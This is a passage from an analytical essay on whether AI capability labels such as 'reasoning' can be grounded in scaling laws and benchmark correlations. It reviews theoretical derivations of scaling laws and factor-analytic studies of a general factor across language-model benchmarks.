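The reply works for the tasks that scale smoothly, but it is weaker as a general defence because nobody can yet say in advance which tasks those are. Lourie and his co-authors sorted their 46 tasks by looking at the results, and they conclude that researchers have to confirm a scaling law for each task and setup before relying on it. Until someone finds a feature that distinguishes the 18 regular tasks from the other 28, the claim that a task scales predictably except when it doesn't is close to the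 Boring reading of a *ceteris paribus* law.

The condition about training text also limits how useful the laws are for the labels. People use "strong at reasoning" mostly to compare models from different companies, which train on different text and often keep it secret. When Hu and colleagues applied the standard formulas to model families outside the data used for fitting, the errors were about four times as large as for new runs of familiar models. "GSM8K accuracy in Delphi models" is a term like Kim's "pain in humans". It can appear in a sound local law, but that law gives a buyer little basis for predicting how another company's model, trained on other text, will perform.

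## Deriving scaling laws from assumptions about data and skills

The scaling law for pretraining loss describes how much models improve as they grow, but it does not explain why loss falls as a power of their size. Kepler's laws of planetary motion, published in 1609 and 1619, also lacked an explanation until Newton derived them from his own laws in 1687. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, put scaling laws in the same class as the early laws of Kepler and Boyle. They argue that a theory of how neural networks learn is emerging, but they admit that nobody yet knows why loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. They consider predicting the exponents from first principles the decisive test of a theory.

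Derivations of scaling laws are the closest thing in AI research to the reductions that Nagel described. A reduction applies to the terms of the derived law. Terms that occur only in the premises belong to the reducing theory, so a derivation that mentions "skills" only in its assumptions does not reduce talk about capabilities.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that what a language model learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. One quantum might be a fact and another a method of adding numbers. They make three assumptions:

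1. A model either has or has not learned a given quantum, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which text calls for the quanta follow a power law. The kth most useful quantum matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

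In the simplest case, each token calls for one quantum. The model's loss on the token is b if it lacks that quantum and a smaller amount, a, if it has it. The average loss of a model that has learned the first n quanta is then

L = a + (b − a) × S(n)

where S(n) is the share of tokens that call for a quantum beyond the first n. Adding up the terms of a power law from n onwards gives roughly another power law, so S(n) is nearly proportional to 1/n^α. With ∝ for "is proportional to", this means that

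L − a ∝ 1/n^α

If α is 1, for example, a model with 10 quanta lacks the quantum it needs on 5.8% of tokens. The share falls to 3.0% with 20 quanta and 1.5% with 40. A model acquires each quantum suddenly, but there are so many that average loss falls smoothly. This would explain how scores on some tasks can jump while loss does not.

### Bridge laws for parameters and data

The formula so far contains the number of quanta but not the number of parameters or the amount of text. The derivation of the gas law reached a similar point when it had an equation for molecular energy and none for temperature. Michaud and colleagues add two assumptions to close the gap. One is that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C, so a model with N parameters has room for N/C of them. Replacing n with N/C gives

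L − a ∝ 1/N^α

which has the same form as the size term and the floor in Hoffmann's formula. The other assumption is that a model learns a quantum only if the training text contains at least τ examples of its use. In D tokens of text, the nth quantum comes up a number of times proportional to D/n^(α+1). The last quantum to reach the threshold therefore has an n proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and

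L − a ∝ 1/D^(α/(α+1))

These two assumptions act as bridge laws, and they have little independent support. Michaud and colleagues offer them as one possible mechanism and do not measure C. There is no obvious reason why a single fact should take up as many parameters as a method of addition. Researchers also have no second way to count the quanta in a model, as physicists had for molecular energy when they calculated it from viscosity.

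The bridge laws make a testable prediction that the exponent for data is always smaller than the exponent for parameters. The original Chinchilla exponents roughly fit, since a parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, and the published value was 0.28. The re-estimated exponents fit badly, because 0.35 for parameters implies 0.26 for data, and the new value was 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper proposes a rival "Domino" model, in which a network starts learning one skill when it finishes another. This model makes the two exponents equal, which is closer to most published results.

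The idea of quanta has also suggested an improvement to the scaling formula. Model size and data both limit the number of quanta learned, so *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the idea to motivate a formula in which the benefit of a larger model depends on how much text is available. Hoffmann's formula lacks this dependence, and Videau and colleagues found that the formula needed correcting for that reason. This is a modest example of a reduction correcting or extending the law it derives, as Nagel wanted.

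### Looking for quanta

Michaud and colleagues first tested their model on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input to a small network specified a subtask and gave a string of 100 ones and zeros. The network had to output whether the sum of three of those digits was odd or even, with a different set of three for each subtask. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly from most to least common, and the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built both the discrete skills and the power-law frequencies into the problem.

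For real text they used Pythia, a family of openly released language models. They left out the largest of the seven models, which did not fit the trend. Across the other six, loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, with exponent 0.083. The theory then implies that the frequency of a quantum is proportional to its rank raised to the power −1.083.

To find the quanta, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped tokens for which small changes to the parameters would affect the loss in similar ways. Tokens in the same group probably rely on the same part of the network. In one group, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that go up by one. The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of about −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it,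 because a range from −1.04 to −1.44 is compatible with parameter exponents from 0.04 to 0.44, which include both Kaplan's 0.076 and Hoffmann's 0.34.

The evidence that quanta are discrete is also mixed. On most tokens, loss fell gradually over several model sizes rather than suddenly at one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such tokens depend on several quanta, but concede that a smooth process might explain the data more simply. They say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. More recently, Kangaslahti and colleagues found sudden improvements when they separated the loss by type of example, according to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026).

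### Derivations without skills

The quantization model does not predict α for a given body of text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculate the exponent for data from two properties of the text.

One is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls as 1/n^β. A correlation estimated from P tokens has a random error of about 1/√P, so a model can detect correlations only up to the distance at which 1/n^β has fallen to 1/√P. That distance is proportional to P^(1/(2β)).

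The other property is how much earlier text helps in predicting the next token. The uncertainty that remains after someone has seen the previous n tokens falls towards a floor as 1/n^γ. If a model makes good use of all the text within the distance it has learned to handle, and none beyond it, then

L − floor ∝ 1/P^(γ/(2β))

In TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, so the predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or about 0.185. Doubling the useful distance takes about 3.4 times as much text and removes about 20% of the excess loss. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions matched the measured curves within the margin of error over most of the range tested.

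By Nagel's standards, this is a better derivation than the quantization model's. Cagnetta and colleagues did not fit β or γ to the scaling curve. They obtained β by counting tokens, but had to estimate γ from the predictions of trained networks. That makes γ less independent, though several kinds of network gave consistent values. They also checked separately that networks quickly learn to use the text within the useful distance. The main limit is scale, because the useful distance in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, while some current models accept more than 100,000.

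Scaling laws may not require power laws in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers to predict the next step of a random walk among 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 links. Neither the links nor the walks followed a power law, but loss still fell as a power of model size and of the amount of data, D. Sampling can produce a power law in D, because estimating the probability of each step by counting gives an expected excess loss proportional to 1/D, whatever the probabilities are. The transformers improved more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.75.

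Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, apply renormalization, a method from physics, to very wide networks. A renormalization calculation sums over some of a system's variables, rescales the rest and repeats, until microscopic details no longer matter (Hohm, 2026, *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*). Peraza Coppola and colleagues split the networks' outputs into mathematical components called modes. If the strengths of the modes follow a power law, the number of modes a network can learn from P examples is proportional to P^(1/(1+α)). The quantization model gives the same formula for quanta, although a mode need not resemble anything people would call a skill.

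The calculation also suggests why a scaling law might hold for networks that differ in detail, since some of these differences fade as the data grows. But it assumes an idealized limit in which a network's internal representations hardly change during training. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, note that real networks are often far from this limit. Hohm describes physicists' accounts of scaling in language models as speculations.

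Quanta, correlations between tokens, sampling error and modes can all produce power laws. A power law in loss is therefore weak evidence that models learn discrete skills.

### Deriving a law about skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) works in the other direction, taking the scaling law for loss as a premise and deriving a law about skills. It is the clearest attempt to formulate a law in terms of skills.

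They treat language as a vast collection of short texts. An unknown process creates each text by drawing k skills at random from a long list and writing something that takes all k of them to understand. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model understands the text. In one example, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and the question is who feared violence. Answering it requires knowing how pronouns work and something about councils and demonstrations. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on questions about texts that require it.

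Arora and Goyal also assume that a model's average loss on the questions closely follows its excess loss on ordinary text, meaning the part above the floor. This assumption is the bridge law of their theory, linking competence to loss. Their reasoning is that a model that cannot tell who feared violence will also be worse at predicting the words that follow.

A model with a low average error could still fail completely on many skills. Arora and Goyal show that random drawing limits how unevenly mistakes can be spread across skills. Suppose that each text needs 16 skills and that a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts. For a fifth of all skills to have mistakes on more than 25% of their texts, those skills would have to fill more than half the places in the failed texts, although they fill only about a fifth of the places overall. A large enough collection almost certainly contains no set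 of failed texts this lopsided, so at least 80% of skills have mistakes on no more than 25% of their texts. If each text needed only 4 skills, the same calculation would guarantee this for only about 61% of skills, barely more than the 60% guaranteed by the average error alone.

The argument extends to combinations of skills. Suppose a larger model makes mistakes on 5% of texts. If the texts are joined in pairs, about 10% of the joined texts contain a mistake. Each joined text draws on 32 random skills, which can be treated as 16 random pairs, so the earlier calculation applies to pairs of skills. The larger model is therefore at least as competent on pairs of skills as the smaller one was on single skills.

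According to the Chinchilla formula, increasing both parameters and data tenfold, which takes about a hundred times the computation, roughly halves the excess loss. The theory therefore predicts that after one such increase a model will be as competent on pairs of skills as it was on single skills, and that after a second it will be as competent on groups of four. With 10,000 skills there are 10³² possible sequences of eight, so a model that was competent on most groups of eight would have to handle combinations it had never seen.

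### How far the theory is about skills

The bridge law is weaker than it looks. Arora and Goyal allow the questions to vary with the model being tested, whereas a benchmark gives every model the same questions. They prove that questions with the required connection to loss exist, but their proof uses artificial ones that ask which of two lists contains the next word. Lourie and his co-authors found that lower loss does not reliably bring higher scores on ordinary benchmarks.

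The proof also uses almost nothing about skills except that they occur at random, so it would work just as well for coloured stickers placed at random, 16 to a text. The theorem therefore applies to real skills only to the extent that they occur at random, and some tend to occur together. A text that requires calculus, for example, usually requires algebra too. Arora and Goyal allow for separate bodies of text, such as mathematics and news, but they still assume that skills are drawn at random within each one.

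The theory does not list any skills, so anyone testing it has to supply them. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) chose 101 from textbooks and Wikipedia, including metaphor, red herring and *modus ponens*. They asked chatbots to write a few sentences on a given topic using k of these skills, chosen at random, and had other language models grade the answers. Most models struggled with three skills, while GPT-4, the strongest tested, did reasonably well with five. The researchers estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills combined skills and a topic in a way that did not appear in its training text.

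These results support the claim that models can combine skills in new ways, but they do not test the predicted doubling. Testing it would require a series of models trained by one method, each with ten times the parameters and data of the one before. The three LLaMA-2 models in the study ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but Meta trained them all on the same amount of text. In addition, Skill-Mix tests writing, while the theory is about answering questions.

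Researchers have more control when they teach the skills themselves. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which builds on Arora and Goyal's framework, adds a skill to a model by training representations of new tokens while keeping all other parameters fixed. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) uses this method to teach six operations on strings of digits separately, then tests all 30 ordered pairs. The experimenters know which skills each task needs and that training never combined two of the new skills, which nobody knows about the questions on a typical reasoning benchmark.

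Other theorists have tried to derive sudden jumps from random combinations of skills. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), a larger model can combine more pairs of skills directly, and a task becomes possible when the skills it needs belong to one large connected group. In a random network, such a group appears once skills have more than one link each on average. It includes about 58% of skills at an average of 1.5 links and 94% at 3, so a task that needs five random skills would go from almost impossible to likely. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) uses a similar network in which advanced skills have simpler ones as prerequisites. Both theories treat skills as points in a random network, and neither derivation depends on what the skills are.

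### Matching skills to capability labels

The quantization model yields laws about loss, parameters and text. Quanta appear only in its premises, as electron orbits did when Bohr derived Balmer's formula. If the model is right, it reduces a law about predicting text but no law about "reasoning" or "coding ability", even if some quanta are skills in the everyday sense. The derivation by Cagnetta and colleagues does not mention skills. Simon and colleagues do not promise to reduce such laws either. They divide the study of deep learning into levels that they compare to physics, biology and psychology, and they place capabilities at the level of psychology, which they call the farthest from the theory they hope for.

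A defender of reduction can reply that quanta might turn out to be real, and that a capability label might stand for a particular set of them. If a task needed only the millionth quantum, scores would stay at chance until models had room for a million quanta, and then jump. If it needed thousands of quanta, spread from the thousandth to the ten-millionth, scores would rise gradually while models grew ten-thousandfold. Michaud and colleagues suggest that this is why some tasks improve suddenly and others smoothly. With a list of the quanta behind each task, researchers could therefore tell in advance which tasks will scale predictably. Downstream scaling laws don't give them a way to do this.

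To match capability labels to quanta, researchers would have to identify the quanta without using benchmark scores, state which ones each task requires, and predict the scores of new models. They could also disable the part of a network that a quantum relies on and check that the model fails only on questions that require that quantum. The quanta would have to be the same in different models. Otherwise, the label would have the problem Kim raised about jade, which is one name for two different minerals.

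The existing method for finding quanta is far from this. Michaud and colleagues applied it only to the smallest Pythia model because it takes so much compute. The group of tokens that continue a sequence of numbers seems to match "sequence continuation", one of the narrow tasks within reasoning. But a model that can add one to the last number may be unable to continue 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13.

If the match succeeds, the quantization model also implies that a single number, n, determines what each model trained on the same text can do, because all of them learn the same quanta in the same order. A model with a higher n would have every skill of a model with a lower one and should do at least as well on every task. Scores on some tasks fall as loss improves, which is evidence against this unless some quanta lower performance. A weaker claim, that models which do well on one task tend to do well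 on others, does not depend on quanta, and anyone with a table of benchmark scores can test it.

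## Correlations among benchmarks and the general factor

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The research organisation Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for a set of tests that all correlate positively with one another. Charles Spearman found one in people's test scores in 1904 and attributed it to a single general intelligence, which he called *g*.

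A positive manifold is the sort of generalization that Nagel's account of reduction needs. "Models that are good at coding are usually good at mathematics" connects one capability label to another and, unlike most scaling laws for task scores, is meant to hold across companies. The generalization might still be an accident of which models exist, and the particular labels in it might not matter.

### One dimension from three benchmarks

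Suppose that a group of models takes three benchmarks, and that every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.8:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mathematics | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Science | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. The analyst first rescales each benchmark's scores to a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variance. Every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation, 0.8, so the three weights are equal, and each is 1/√3. The plain sum of the three scores has a variance of 3 + 6 × 0.8, or 7.8. Multiplying each score by 1/√3 divides this variance by 3, which gives 2.6. The first component therefore accounts for 2.6/3 of the total variance, or about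 87%.

If every correlation were 0.4, the same calculation would give 60%. With no correlation it would give 33%, because the first component of three scores always accounts for at least a third of the variance. A share of 60% is therefore only 27 percentage points above the minimum.

Factor analysis divides each score into a part that depends on one or more shared factors and a part specific to the benchmark, which includes luck. A benchmark's loading on a factor measures how strongly its scores depend on that factor. With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so if every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.8, each loading is √0.8, or about 0.89. The factor then accounts for 80% of the variance, and it would account for 40% if the correlations were all 0.4. Principal component analysis gives higher figures because its components include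 some of the variance specific to single benchmarks. Some papers instead report a factor's share of the *common* variance, meaning only the variance due to shared factors. That share would be 100% in both examples. Percentages from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

Analysts also have to decide how many factors to keep. In parallel analysis, a popular method, they generate random tables with as many models and benchmarks as the real one, and keep a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in 95% of the random tables.

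### From human tests to language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and kept three factors, labelled language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The sample was small for this kind of analysis and the three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards, but a second, Bayesian analysis gave similar results.

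In a much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) tested 591 models from a public leaderboard, after removing thousands of near-duplicates. They used a psychological theory of human abilities to group 12 tests under four abilities. All the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with a usual average of 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

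Part of the difference comes from the tests. Several of the AI benchmarks had over a thousand questions, so luck hardly affected the scores, and none tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac also dropped questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test, which may have raised the correlations a little. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, still above the human figure.

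The statistical model with the four human abilities did not fit, because it implied negative variances, which are impossible. The researchers settled on a general factor plus a smaller one that combined knowledge and reading. The pattern Spearman found in people therefore also appeared in language models, but the more detailed structure that psychologists have built on it did not.

### Predicting scores from three numbers

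Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to make scaling laws hold across families of models by putting a few capability numbers between computation and task scores. Their hypothesis has three equations:

B ≈ γ · S

S ≈ θ log C + ν

ln(E/(1 − E)) ≈ β · S + α

S is a short list of capability numbers for a model, and the dot means to multiply each number by its weight and add the results. In the first equation, B is the model's error on a standard benchmark, and each benchmark has its own weights, γ. In the second, C is the amount of computation used to train the model, and the constants θ and ν differ between model families. In the third, E is the model's error on another task, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and β and α depend on the task but not on the model family.

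In these equations, model families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into S. Suppose S is a single number, and one family reaches S = 3 with 10²² operations while another needs 10²³. The equations predict that a model from each family with S = 3 will do equally well on the further task, despite the tenfold difference in training computation.

The researchers calculated S from the benchmark scores of 77 models in 21 families. The first principal component, roughly an average of all the benchmark scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

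They then tested the third equation on models they had not used to fit it. For word unscrambling and questions in Persian, two tasks on which ability had seemed to appear suddenly, they fitted the equation to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B. It predicted the scores of 30 larger models well, and much better than computation alone did. In another test, they fitted it to weaker models and predicted how GPT-4 would do as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions to complete a task. They also published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions were still accurate when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

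The agent test is weaker evidence than the others because it held out only one or two models on each benchmark. S is a weighted sum of scores, so the third equation predicts scores from other scores without showing that a hidden trait produces them. But an experimental law doesn't need a hidden trait. The evidence for this one is unusually good for a regularity that covers models from many companies, because its predictions about models that did not yet exist were correct.

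### Separating size from capability

Larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, so the general factor could just be a measure of model size. Ryan Kearns argues for this in his thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the common variance, and scores on that factor rose with the number of parameters.

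In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, each capability depends on the logarithm of the parameter count, and the scores depend on the capabilities. The model also transforms the scores to stretch differences near the bottom and top of each scale. Three sizeable factors, which account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, replace the dominant one. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusory proxy for model size.

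His own comparisons do not support such a strong conclusion. When he transformed the scores but left size out, the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation itself broke up the dominant factor. Size accounted for only 47% of the variation in that factor. Removing the effect of size from every score reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the correlation remained.

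Kearns also used the structured model to predict scores on held-out tasks. Its average error was 1.16, versus 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the difference came from one task, which involves working out when somebody could have gone somewhere. Including model size is still a good idea because developers can choose it, which nobody can do with a person's *g*. But these results do not show that the general factor is just size.

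### Release dates and new training methods

Companies often keep the size of their best models secret, so studies of leading models have used release dates instead. Scores on two benchmarks can correlate simply because both rise over time, just as shoe size and vocabulary correlate among children aged 4 to 14 because both grow with age. Epoch AI warns that a table running from GPT-2 to recent models has this problem, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

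Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. On the 19 with complete results on five benchmarks, the first component had 90% of the variance. After he removed the steady improvement over time, it still had 77%. He also analysed each period of development separately, using four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
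|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's view, the general factor strengthened while every company was building larger models by much the same recipe, because all abilities improved together. It then weakened when companies began to specialise, and weakened further when they trained models to reason at length before answering.

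The last row is weak evidence because it covers only four models. Their scores can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component had to account for at least a third of the variance, and Krakauer could not run his significance test on so few models. The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on only eight models and then seven. It could also be a ceiling effect. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, the differences between them shrink and luck accounts for more of what remains, which lowers correlations even if abilities are as closely linked as before. Krakauer's test found a general factor in every period where he could apply it, and never found a second one.

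Newer data suggest that the general factor persisted after the change in training. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a snapshot of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from July 2026, nearly two years after the first of Krakauer's reasoning models. The snapshot covers 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning or effort setting, and 96 of them had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Across those 96, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. Parallel analysis kept one factor, and the first principal component explained 79% of the total variance.

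Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. In Zhu's three-factor analysis, adjusting every score for date lowered the leading factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just below the 15 that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a substantial effect. Its 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so date could have no effect or a very large one.

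Zhu then tried to predict each of the twelve benchmarks from the other eleven. Four were "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools. A simple average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation on these four, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was small but statistically clear, and it was similar on the other eight benchmarks. But it appeared only with linear methods, which predict from weighted sums. With methods based on decision trees, which split the models by a series of yes-or-no questions, the simple average predicted better than the three factors. The linear methods were more accurate overall, so the extra factors probably contain some information, but the evidence for them depends on the choice of method.

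### A summary or a common cause

A general factor summarizes correlations, but it need not cause them. Similarly, a consumer price index rises when most prices rise, but it doesn't make bread more expensive. Krakauer draws the same distinction for intelligence between *psychometric g*, the first component of a set of test scores, and *psychological g*, which would be a single capacity that makes people do well on all of them.

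Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any such capacity. In his sampling theory, the mind has many independent elements, and each test draws on a different sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 elements, three tests each draw on a random 800 of them, and a test's score is the sum of the elements it draws on. Any two tests will share about 640 elements, so their correlation will be about 640/800, or 0.8. This reproduces the table of correlations for coding, mathematics and science. The first component again accounts for 87% of the variance, even though the elements are independent.

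Language models could easily work this way. Arora and Goyal's theory also treats each text as a random draw from a long list of skills. A larger model might have more of the elements, which would make the general factor rise with size even if no single ability lay behind it. The correlation of 0.54 that Ilić and Gignac found between their general factor and the number of parameters is therefore consistent with both Thomson's theory and Spearman's.

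AI benchmark scores could also correlate because developers invest in many abilities at once, an explanation that human psychology lacks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for all of that work.

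Epoch AI finds a slight hint that the correlations among benchmarks depend on what developers choose to train for, rather than on a single general ability. The hint comes from a second component, which is on the border of statistical significance. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Models with high scores tend to be strong at operating computers and weak at vision and the hardest mathematics, which matches Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on coding agents. If one ability governed everything, that focus should have improved advanced mathematics too. But Epoch AI does not consider the evidence strong. Training models in one area and testing them in another would distinguish the two explanations better than more correlations could.

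A reduction could derive the correlations in either world. The difference matters more when people use the factor in explanations. "This model is good at law because it is generally capable" is an explanation in the deep world, but in the contingent world it means only that the model is good at law and at most other things.

### Models as such, or the models of today

A single pair of negatively correlated benchmarks would refute the claim that all benchmarks correlate positively, whereas the claim that test scores have a first component could not be false. The general pattern of positive correlations recurred in Zhu's data, even though all twelve benchmarks and most of the models are newer than the study by Burnell and colleagues. Ruan and colleagues also showed that the performance of weak models can help predict that of strong ones.

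The claim that abilities correlate has to be about general-purpose language models, not all AI systems. As Epoch AI points out, AlphaGo could beat any human at Go but could do nothing else. Even general-purpose models are not independent cases, because the companies that make them share training text, aim at the same customers and know which benchmarks their models will face. Companies may also withhold weak or lopsided models, and Kearns mentions this kind of selection as a reason to doubt that the released models represent any wider population. No company sells a model that excels at chemistry but cannot follow a recipe, though researchers have studied some specialised models, including several in Ruan and colleagues' sample that were trained mainly on code.

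A developer could create an exception to the correlation among benchmarks by training a language model to solve chemistry problems and answer every other question with nonsense. Anyone who knew about the training could predict this exception before seeing a score. A reasonable statement of the regularity is that language models trained on a broad mixture of text, and then trained further to be useful for many purposes, tend to rank similarly on any two tests of knowledge or problem solving. This claim is falsifiable, covers models nobody has built yet, and continued to hold after reasoning models arrived. Its main weakness is that companies seldom disclose enough for outsiders to check whether a model was trained this way.

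This makes it a better candidate for an experimental law than a trend in Popper's sense, although a vague one. The strength of the general factor varies between datasets. The first component accounted for about half of the variance in Epoch AI's data, which covered several dozen benchmarks, and 90% on Krakauer's five. When Krakauer used a different set of six benchmarks, with only nine models, the correlation between HumanEval, a programming test, and a hard test of general knowledge was 0.04. A reduction could aim to derive the positive correlations, but not a single value for their strength.

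### What is left for "reasoning"

A law about the general factor would support capability labels less than one might expect. "Models that are good at coding are usually good at mathematics" is true, but it remains true if we replace "coding" with "history" or "mathematics" with "reading". If any label can replace any other, the law is about doing well on tests, and the specific labels add nothing to it. For "reasoning" to name a distinct ability, tests of reasoning must have something in common beyond what they share with every other test. Kearns applies this point to mathematics, where there is no evidence for a distinct ability if scores on one mathematics benchmark predict scores on another no better than scores on a geography quiz do.

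By that standard, broad categories have a little content. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. But the three tests that Ilić and Gignac classed as fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, correlated with one another at 0.45, 0.58 and 0.62, below the average of 0.73 for the whole set. One of them, HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, correlated at 0.95 with a reading test. One of the other two had only 51 questions, so random error lowered its correlations somewhat, but the three tests still look more like measures of separate skills than of one.

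Correlations that remain after removing the general factor are hard to interpret, because removing it can itself make them negative. When Krakauer did this with five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs in which models gain one ability at the expense of another. But arithmetic alone would make the average about −1/4, whatever the models are like. The first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so once it is removed, each model's five remainders must add up to nearly zero. A model that is above its own general level on some tests therefore has to be below it on others.

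Two pairs of benchmarks stayed positively correlated. Krakauer calls the first pair, a set of competition mathematics problems and the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, a reasoning cluster. He calls the second pair, HumanEval and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, execution. The correlation within the reasoning cluster fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between his second and third periods, though he had only seven models in each.

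Different studies also apply the word "reasoning" to different groups of tests. The analysis by Burnell and colleagues puts both GSM8K and competition mathematics in the reasoning factor. Krakauer's separates them and does not count GSM8K as reasoning. Ruan and colleagues use "reasoning capability" for a component that emphasises mathematics and coding, while Zhu's three-factor analysis groups GPQA Diamond with a test of instruction following rather than with a test of research-level physics. In each case the researchers chose the names after seeing which tests went together.

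The number of dimensions varies as well:

| Study | Models | Tests | Dimensions kept | Largest dimension's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% of common variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 smaller | 66% of total variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | 3 | about 80% of total variance |
| Kearns, ordinary analysis | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of common variance |
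| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79% of total variance |

Zhu cites another study, by Maimon and colleagues, that found eight factors in 60 models. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a method for rating what test questions demand, attributes such conflicts partly to a lack of diversity in the tests. Psychologists took decades to develop sufficiently diverse tests for people. The number of factors also depends on the rule for keeping them. On Zhu's data, parallel analysis keeps one factor, while a criterion that rewards closeness of fit selects four. Transforming the scores can also weaken or strengthen a dominant factor, since the transformation that broke up Kearns's made Zhu's larger.

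Some newer studies test single labels more directly. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models on creative tasks in six domains and found that one creativity factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning. This is the right kind of check, but it addresses only one alternative explanation. Scores in the six domains might still correlate because of a general factor that also affects knowledge, coding and other abilities, so the next step would be to control for that factor as a whole.

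Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted three tests that clinicians use on people. They found that scores on these tests correlate with scores on general benchmarks, but that the tests also measure something else, which the tests' labels do not always describe. In the test of spatial working memory, a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty. People who had a record of their past moves scored 0.98 out of 1. Several models scored near zero on a hard version that used pictures, even with that record, and GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the pictures. A low score on this test of "working memory" can therefore reflect difficulty in using pictures.

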